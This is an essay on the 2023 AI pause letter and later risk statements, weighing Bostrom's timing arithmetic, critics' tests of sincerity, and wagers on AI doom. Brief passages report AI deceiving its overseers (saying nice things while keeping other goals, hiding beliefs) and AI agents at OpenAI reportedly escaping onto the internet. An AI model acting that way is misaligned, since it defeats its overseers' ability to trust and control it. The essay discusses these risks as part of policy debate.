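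His first calculation uses only life expectancy. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, people could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Building it immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means x is below about 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years, x would have to be below one third.

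The 97 percent figure depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future the same as the next one. With Bostrom's death rate, 10 percent growth and a risk aversion of 2, Jones's formula gives a highest acceptable risk of about 50 percent. Jones assumes a longer life expectancy and discounts the future by 1 percent a year, which together lower the limit by nearly half.

Bostrom then asked how long to wait if safety work gradually lowers the risk. When the initial risk is low, the best course is usually to launch at once. When it is higher, it is better to wait, but typically for less than ten years. The best wait is longest when safety work makes slow but useful progress. If progress is very fast, the risk soon falls far enough to launch. If there is almost no progress, waiting achieves little, so it is better to launch at once unless the danger is so extreme that nobody should ever launch.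 Discounting the future makes the waits longer in this model, because the centuries of extra life count for less.

Bostrom's more detailed model divides safety research into two phases. Before artificial general intelligence exists, researchers can study only weaker systems, and progress is moderate. Once it exists, they can study it directly, and he assumes a burst of rapid progress lasting weeks or months, a year or so of fairly fast progress, and then diminishing returns. In many of his cases the best plan is to build it quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also recommends basing the length of the pause on test results rather than fixing it in advance.

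The 2023 letter asked for a pause before artificial general intelligence existed. On Bostrom's assumptions, a month of waiting at that stage achieves less than a month just after it is built. His plan resembles the surgical pause and has the same weakness. A company that has just built such a valuable system, with rivals close behind, will be under more pressure not to wait than OpenAI was in 2023. Bostrom thinks a later pause is easier to choose deliberately, because leaders may by then be more concerned with deploying the system wisely. That may be true of a laboratory with a comfortable lead over its rivals.

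He also listed ways a pause might do harm. Most were familiar from 2023, including overhang, permanent bans and work moving to less scrupulous places. He added that an exemption for national security could push AI into military hands, where fewer people could scrutinise it. One reader objected that nearly all of these harms would come from a pause that fails, so they aren't reasons to oppose one that succeeds. Supporters still have to consider how likely a pause is to fail.

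In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counted only the interests of people now alive. He explained in a note above the LessWrong version that he had also meant to analyse the question from the standpoint of reducing existential risk, but left this out for length. The omission largely determines his result, because future people would gain from nearly any delay that made extinction less likely, and none of them would die during it.

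In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, another critic pointed out that ordinary people want happy lives for their children and do not want the world to end, and that counting life-years misses both. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours waiting while concern for ageing parents favours speed. He agreed that the wish for the world to continue needed separate treatment, and said he would not defend his standpoint as the correct one. A different reader complained that he had barely examined whether medicine might defeat ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom had conceded that people could reasonably wait much longer if such a breakthrough were in sight.

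Bostrom observed that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable, and that a society that prioritizes the worst off should launch sooner. But a healthy 20-year-old would face the same risk of death without having chosen it. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58 and had his own chances of reaching 65 in mind, called Bostrom's paper a case for accelerating AI and found that position abhorrent.

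### Twenty percent against fifty

Alexander had weighed the same choice in October 2023, in Astral Codex Ten's account of the pause debate. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 percent, down from 33 percent in March. But he thought a future without AI would be "short and grim", and that within a century humanity would probably be dead or sliding towards something like Venezuela. He considered engineered plagues the most likely cause of death. If they didn't come, he expected stagnation, falling birth rates and growing tyranny to cause the decline.

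He therefore thought never building AI would be worse than building it, but he denied that this obliged him to support going as fast as possible. He thought short, carefully designed pauses could greatly improve the odds that AI went well without adding much to the risk of collapse.

Some arithmetic supports him. If the 50 percent risk runs at a constant rate through the century and AI would remove it on arrival, each six months of delay adds about 0.35 points. A pause that long therefore has to cut a 20 percent risk from AI by about one part in 58 to offset the added risk. Alexander expected the other dangers to take a few generations to become critical, so an early delay would add even less risk. On the same constant rate, however, holding AI back for thirty years, about the longest he thought possible, would add 19 points, nearly as much as the whole risk from AI.

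## Was signing the letter a fair test of taking the risk seriously?

Alexander thought AI had roughly a one-in-five chance of destroying the world but still considered a simple six-month pause counterproductive. Yet in the spring of 2023, people on both sides judged the letter's signers by their decision to sign.

Cowen ended "The permanent pause?" on Marginal Revolution by suggesting that the letter was evidence that its signatories were "not so very good at predicting the future". They had offered few practical recommendations and, he thought, showed no awareness of how politics works. By this argument, if they were naive about Congress, readers had less reason to trust them about superintelligence.

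This argument has some merit, because the case for a pause rests partly on forecasts about institutions. But people can ask for a pause without expecting to get one. Max Tegmark, the co-founder of the Future of Life Institute who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected it to stop the companies. Mowshowitz hadn't given the pause much chance either, and the companies did not pause.

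Cowen also complained on Twitter that the list lacked clergy, politicians and others. Mowshowitz compared this to a venture capitalist deciding that anyone bad at marketing must be bad at everything.

### Aaronson's four questions

Aaronson asked whether the signatories' reasons were coherent. Three of his questions, on the printing press, the choice of six months and when to resume, were about the policy. In the fourth, he asked whether the signatories had been ridiculing GPT as a "stochastic parrot" with no common sense until about a week earlier. If GPT-4 was dangerous because it was too stupid, he argued, GPT-5 should be smarter and therefore safer, and laboratories ought to hurry. If it was dangerous because it was too clever, why couldn't they say so?

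Aaronson thought Yudkowsky and his allies could answer all four. They could say that AI is unlike the printing press because it could become to us what we are to orangutans, and that six months is far too short but better than nothing. They could also say that it will be safe to resume only when we can explain mathematically why the systems won't do anything bad, and that GPT-4 is terrifying because it is extremely impressive. Aaronson did not share this position but found it consistent. He was "deeply confused" by people who signed while still playing down both GPT's abilities and the predictions of disaster. He would have been less puzzled if they had argued openly that Europe should have paused the printing press to avert its religious wars.

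His fourth question is a problem for fewer people than he implied. Someone can think a chatbot is both unreliable and dangerous, because people trust unreliable systems with medical questions and news. A better model might make fewer mistakes and still do more harm if people relied on it for more. The question is a problem for anyone who first called GPT worthless and then called it a threat to humanity's existence without explaining the change.

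Mowshowitz agreed that people like him had an easy answer, since they were impressed by GPT-4 and worried about its successors. He found Aaronson "far too cynical" for suggesting that a six-month pause was just long enough for academics to get their papers into conferences.

Aaronson did not sign, though he reported that some people at OpenAI had forcefully advocated slowing down. He said one major human tragedy caused by a generative model might be enough to change his mind. He could imagine a story that began with training GPT-5 and ended with everyone dead, but he found too many gaps in it. He could equally imagine GPT-5 saving the world, and he didn't see why the first story was a thousand times more likely than the second. A commenter on his blog replied that even odds would be enough to justify Yudkowsky's plan. The commenter was right about the arithmetic, since an even chance of extinction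 is a very bad bet unless success is at least as good as extinction is bad.

### What Yudkowsky asked for instead

Yudkowsky, whose position was the most consistent, refused to sign. He wrote in TIME that the moratorium would be better than none and that he respected everyone who had supported it, but he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

Eliezer Yudkowsky expected that if anyone built a sufficiently powerful AI under present conditions, everyone and all other life on Earth would die soon afterwards. The AI would kill people without hating them, because it would have other uses for their atoms. He thought surviving it was possible in principle but would take preparation and new scientific ideas. The field had needed more than sixty years to reach GPT-4, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least thirty. Researchers could not learn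 from a failed attempt, as they usually do, because nobody would survive it. He had no confidence in the companies, since OpenAI planned to have a future AI do the alignment work and DeepMind, he wrote, had no plan at all.

He therefore demanded an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut down all large chip clusters, track every sale of the chips used in them, and set a ceiling on training compute. They would lower the ceiling as methods improved, which at least addresses the weakening of a fixed limit over time. He argued that if a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. He considered an exception for AI trained only on biology, not internet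 text, but was ready to drop it if it complicated matters.

Many readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky clarified two days later that a country should not be deterred from bombing a data centre by the owner's nuclear weapons, and that he still opposed using such weapons first. He admitted that treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them, and that attacking a country that hadn't signed would be extraordinary, though he cited Israel's 1981 air strike on an Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He did not expect anyone to adopt the plan.

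Some critics argued that people who really expected extinction would call for violence, so those who didn't call for it must not believe what they said. When Yudkowsky proposed a treaty backed by force, other critics called that violence, so he could not satisfy both groups. Cowen suggested instead that speaking so openly was a sign that Yudkowsky was not so intelligent. Mowshowitz pointed out that if Cowen is right that intelligent beings hide their true beliefs, we should expect highly intelligent AI systems to hide theirs.

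### What a signature could show

A signature might mean that someone believed AI could kill everyone, thought this particular pause was good policy, or wanted to strengthen a coalition whose members agreed on little else. People held these beliefs and motives in nearly every combination.

| Person | View of the danger | Response to the letter | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Extinction is the expected result | Refused | It asked for too little |
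| Nate Soares, of Yudkowsky's institute | Much the same | Signed | A step in the right direction |
| Aaronson's academic colleague | Sceptical of AI doom | Signed | New models kept making safety papers obsolete |
| Jessica Taylor, AI researcher | Language models won't lead to general intelligence | Refused | They distract people from more dangerous work |
| Robin Hanson | Little risk | Opposed | Only an indefinite pause could ensure safety |
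| Zvi Mowshowitz | Doom is the default for AI smarter than people | Welcomed it, didn't sign | Too many flaws |

Yudkowsky and Soares worked at the same institute and made the same forecast. They disagreed only about whether to sign a letter they both thought asked for too little. Taylor had the more unusual view that money and attention spent on language models made artificial general intelligence less likely, so someone who feared it could reasonably want the companies to keep developing language models.

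Signing the letter was only weak evidence that someone feared extinction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 percent of the people who read the letter feared extinction, and that 40 percent of them signed, against 20 percent of everyone else. A signatory would then have an 18 percent chance of fearing extinction, compared with 8 percent for someone who refused. Asking people a single question about their views would be far more informative.

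Elon Musk's signature is even weaker evidence of how seriously he took the risk. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) reported it on 29 March. The month before, the press had reported that he was recruiting a team to build a rival to OpenAI, and in July he announced the company, xAI. A pause would have hardly held him back, because a new company with no model could have gone on hiring people and buying chips while OpenAI and Google held back their largest runs. His signature fits the suspicion that he wanted to catch up, but it fits equally well with a sincere fear of AI, which he had been expressing for years. If he had already been training a model and offered to stop, that would have been good evidence that he was sincere.

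Others gave reasons that had little to do with whether the pause would work. One signatory, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for the *FLI open letter*, argued that Americans are 4 percent of the world's population, and that American companies, by racing ahead, were imposing a risk of extinction on the other 96 percent without their consent.

### Signing something you only partly believe

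Mowshowitz defended people who signed despite doubts. He argued that a joint letter never says exactly what any one signatory would have written, and that two pages can't settle the details of a new regulator. He wrote that if you insist on agreeing with every later step before you support the first, "your kind can't coordinate, and won't." He compared Cowen's objections to refusing to call for a ceasefire and a peace conference until the two sides had agreed on their future trade rules.

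This is a good answer to critics who wanted more detail, but a weaker one to people who thought particular sentences in the letter were false. One LessWrong commenter worried about what would happen if the companies paused, agreed on some protocols and announced that these made their systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A signatory who objected that no such protocols existed could expect the reply, "Then why on Earth did you sign", and the companies would have reason not to trust that person's public statements again.

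Somebody replied that the drafters had asked for at least six months, so signing did not imply that the work could be finished in that time. The commenter conceded the point, thought about it overnight and still declined to sign. He disliked the threat of a government moratorium because he expected officials with vague new powers to become corrupt and make everything worse. His objection was close to Cowen's public-choice argument, though he took the risk of extinction seriously.

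Aschenbrenner's fear of crying wolf also presupposes concern about the risk. People have reason to save an alarm for later only if they think they might need it.

Mowshowitz came to agree with part of this. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he wrote in October 2025 that he had been wrong to be happy that the "deeply flawed" letter existed. In his account, opponents had since used it to attack anyone who said that advanced AI might be dangerous, claiming that any such person must have wanted the 2023 pause or must want one now, which was usually untrue. He also thought the letter had weakened the better statement that followed it in May 2023. His concern that opponents treated belief in the danger and support for the pause as the same thing was slightly different from Aschenbrenner's fear that people would stop listening.

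### The debate without a defender

The Effective Altruism Forum's debate of September 2023 showed that people could believe in the danger without supporting the pause. Many of the participants had signed the letter, but according to Astral Codex Ten, the organisers could not find anyone to argue for what it requested. Alexander sorted the participants' views into five options. The last column of the table gives the main assumption behind each.

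| Option | What would happen | What its supporters have to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | Companies stop large training runs now, for six months or somewhat longer | The time would be useful now, and rivals wouldn't gain much |
| Surgical pause | The leading companies wait until just before AI becomes dangerous, then stop for less time than their lead | They can tell when danger is near and how far ahead they are |
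| Regulatory pause | Companies stop until an agency exists that can examine each new system | The agency can recognise a dangerous system |
| Total stop | Governments ban frontier training for as long as they can | Even testing a dangerous system is too risky, and enforcement can last for decades |
| No pause | Companies carry on | Alignment is going well, or a pause would make things worse |

Manheim and Larsen proposed versions of the regulatory pause. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, defended a total stop, and Belrose argued for no pause. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, didn't fit the categories. He worried mostly that AI would concentrate power in the hands of dictators or corporations, and he would have supported rules that helped small laboratories catch up.

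Alexander complained that most people "posted their manifesto and went home". The exception was an argument under Belrose's post, which the participants did not settle. Companies had succeeded in getting chatbots to behave, for instance by refusing to make racist remarks, and she thought this suggested that alignment was going fairly well. Others answered that a system could learn to say nice things to the people who control it while keeping different goals, so good behaviour was no evidence of safety and might even be a bad sign.

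Manheim concluded that the participants differed mostly in their predictions and hardly at all in their values. People who were optimistic about alignment opposed a pause, and he thought most of the pessimists would change their minds if they saw evidence that particular systems were safe. If he is right, whether these people wanted a pause is reasonable evidence of how hard they thought alignment would be, but poor evidence of how much they cared about extinction.

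### Later statements

The organisers of later statements took more care over what a signature would mean. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, from May 2023, is a single sentence that begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It recommends no policy. The centre wanted to make it easier for experts to voice such fears and to show how many others shared them. Mowshowitz, who had refused to sign the pause letter in March, signed this statement.

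| Statement | Must a signatory fear catastrophe? | Must a signatory want a halt now? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | No, worry about jobs or propaganda is enough | Yes, for at least six months |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Yes | No |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Largely, since it treats superintelligence as unsafe until scientists agree otherwise | Only to attempts at superintelligence |
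| Laboratory employees' letter, July 2026 | No | No, only to prepare the means of slowing down |

The 2025 statement reopened the argument about vague requests. More than 32,000 people had signed it within days, including Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, so it had the political breadth that Cowen had complained was missing. The policy writer Dean Ball objected that nobody would enjoy signing any real policy that put the statement into effect, because enforcement would take a global body with enormous power. Tegmark replied that people were right to call for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour was much easier to ban. He also said he would have kept quiet if the organisers had written that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to the condition "until proven safe" because he couldn't see how existing research would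 continue under it.

Signatures on even a carefully drafted statement don't reliably show who takes the risk seriously. The LessWrong post *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* answers objections from alignment researchers who agreed with such a ban but would not sign a short statement supporting it. People may refuse because they dislike the wording, or public statements in general.

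The open letter from employees of the leading laboratories went furthest in separating concern about the risk from support for a pause. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, attributed its success partly to three choices. The employees asked companies and governments to lay the groundwork for slowing down without asking anyone to slow down yet, they wrote of "pacing" rather than pausing, and they did not spell out the full extent of the danger. People with very different fears could therefore sign, so the letter was better suited to building a coalition than the 2023 letter, but signing it was a worse test of what someone believed.

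### Would a believer bet on disaster?

Cowen also proposed a financial test. He argued that people who expect a catastrophe should be short the market, holding investments that gain when share prices fall. If they aren't, he suggested, perhaps they don't believe what they say. He collected the usual excuses for not shorting and called them "first-order wrong". When someone asked why they should have to gamble, he replied that, given their other views, shorting would be hedging.

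The obvious objection is that AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe would probably be very profitable first, so people worried about it should buy shares in AI companies. This objection was in circulation by November 2024, when the essay "The end times portfolio is long" set out both sides. Climateer Investing's *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) later reposted the essay.

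Cowen tried again in the Marginal Revolution post *Mistakes in financial economics* (August 2026). He told worriers to buy puts, contracts that let the holder sell shares at a fixed price and so pay out if the market drops. If they thought markets were bad at pricing remote risks, he argued, they had even more reason to buy, because the puts would be cheap. He would not accept purchases of shares as evidence, since a person can be completely wrong and still earn a normal return on them. "It is your shorts, whether explicit or implicit, that reveal your true soul," he wrote. He also mentioned the trader Victor Niederhoffer's view that an investor should never hold a net bet against an asset, and admitted that his own was "not so different".

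Whether a put is worth buying depends on how likely the market is to slump before it expires. Suppose it costs $3 and pays $30 in a slump. Leaving aside its value as insurance, it is worth buying if the probability of a slump is above 10 percent, which is the cost divided by the payout. The probability of extinction doesn't enter the calculation, because nobody can collect after extinction. At these prices, someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI will kill everyone without much warning, and a 5 percent chance of a slump before then, should not buy the put, while someone who thinks AI is harmless and its share prices are a bubble probably should.

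Yglesias made this point without the algebra on 10 September. People who worry about AI safety believe that AI will soon become transformative and that this carries some chance of killing everyone. For an investor, the first belief matters much more. Such people had mostly given him bullish investment advice, such as buying Nvidia, taking a job at Anthropic and accepting shares as pay, or buying options that pay out if the whole market soars. The Nvidia advice had paid off well. He wrote that, in financial terms, the opposite of their view was that AI is a bubble. But he found it "a little embarrassing" that worriers and enthusiasts were so hard to tell apart by their investments.

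His reply works best for people who share Yudkowsky's forecast. Yudkowsky had warned in TIME that a laboratory might cross a critical threshold without noticing, and a put is useless in that case. The reply works less well for somebody who expects the harm to arrive in stages. Amodei fears that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within a year. That would probably wreck share prices but leave most people alive to collect on a put, so Cowen's question is a fair one for Amodei.

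Even then, investors might learn of the danger late. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that AI agents inside OpenAI got out onto the internet in May 2026 and that the company began to admit it only at the end of July.

Interest rates offer a better market test than puts. On 16 September Cowen (2026), in *Wednesday assorted links*, passed on a remark by Yglesias that if AI would either kill everyone or make shareholders fabulously rich, nobody would lend money at 5 percent. The reasoning can be written out. A lender gives up a dollar today for 1 + r dollars next year, where r is the interest rate after inflation. The lender will enjoy that money only if still alive, and will value it less if everyone is richer by then. Let h be the chance of extinction during the year, g the growth of income, and 0.99 the value of next year's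 wellbeing compared with this year's. With a risk aversion of 1, the lender breaks even when

1 + r = (1 + g) / (0.99 × (1 − h)).

At 2 percent growth and no risk of extinction, the interest rate r is about 3 percent. A 5 percent risk raises it to 8.5 percent, growth of 10 percent raises it to about 11, and both together raise it to 17. So if long-term rates stay ordinary, lenders as a group expect neither disaster nor explosive growth soon. That is some evidence for Cowen's doubts about doom, and equally strong evidence against the enthusiasts. But lenders' expectations can't show whether a particular worrier is sincere, unless that person passes up the chance to borrow heavily at a fixed rate.

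Smith (2026), in *Roundup #88*, described a public wager on whether AI will bring explosive economic growth, with a pot of $425,000 and about seven years to run. Most of those backing fast growth are AI researchers, and most of those against are economists. The bet is on growth of 15 percent a year, far more than AI experts forecast in a recent survey. The wager tests whether AI will be transformative, but not whether it will be fatal.

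In 2017, Yudkowsky and Bryan Caplan, another George Mason economist, found a way to bet on extinction. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front, and Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. This gives the person who expects doom the money while it is still useful. If Yudkowsky had instead borrowed the $100 at 2 percent above inflation, he would owe about $129 after thirteen years. The bet was better for him than the loan if he put the chance of doom by 2030 above roughly 35 percent. It is a much clearer statement of belief than a signature or a put, although the stake was only $100.

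### Aaronson in 2026

Aaronson had refused to sign because he could not explain how GPT-5 would lead to disaster, but he later decided that he had been asking for the wrong kind of proof. Huxiu's *奇迹与恐惧的年代* (2026), a Chinese profile of him, recounts a 2009 conversation in which Yudkowsky asked when superhuman AI would arrive and Aaronson answered that it might take a thousand years, or several thousand. He has since blamed his habit of assuming that the world would stay as it was and putting the whole burden of proof on people who predicted drastic change. Cowen's rule for the extinction debate also puts the burden on them.

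In the September 2026 post that Tabarrok shared, Aaronson wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge civilization would face in their lifetimes, "and you and I were wrong about it". He granted that the rationalists could look like a cult and Yudkowsky like a prophet, but he thought people now had to accept only the news, not any argument or extrapolation. He changed his mind because of AI's success in mathematics, above all its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, and not because of the human tragedy he had named in 2023.

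People who both mocked AI and wanted to stop it had puzzled Smith in 2023, but they had since become less common. He counted progressives who could not admit that AI worked among the main opponents of a slowdown. They were in conflict with other progressives who thought AI was dangerous.

Aaronson did not say that everyone would die, and he still saw enormous uncertainty about how people would live from then on. He refused to sign the letter in 2023, but after leaving OpenAI in 2024 he backed SB 1047, a California bill, later vetoed by the governor, that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm.
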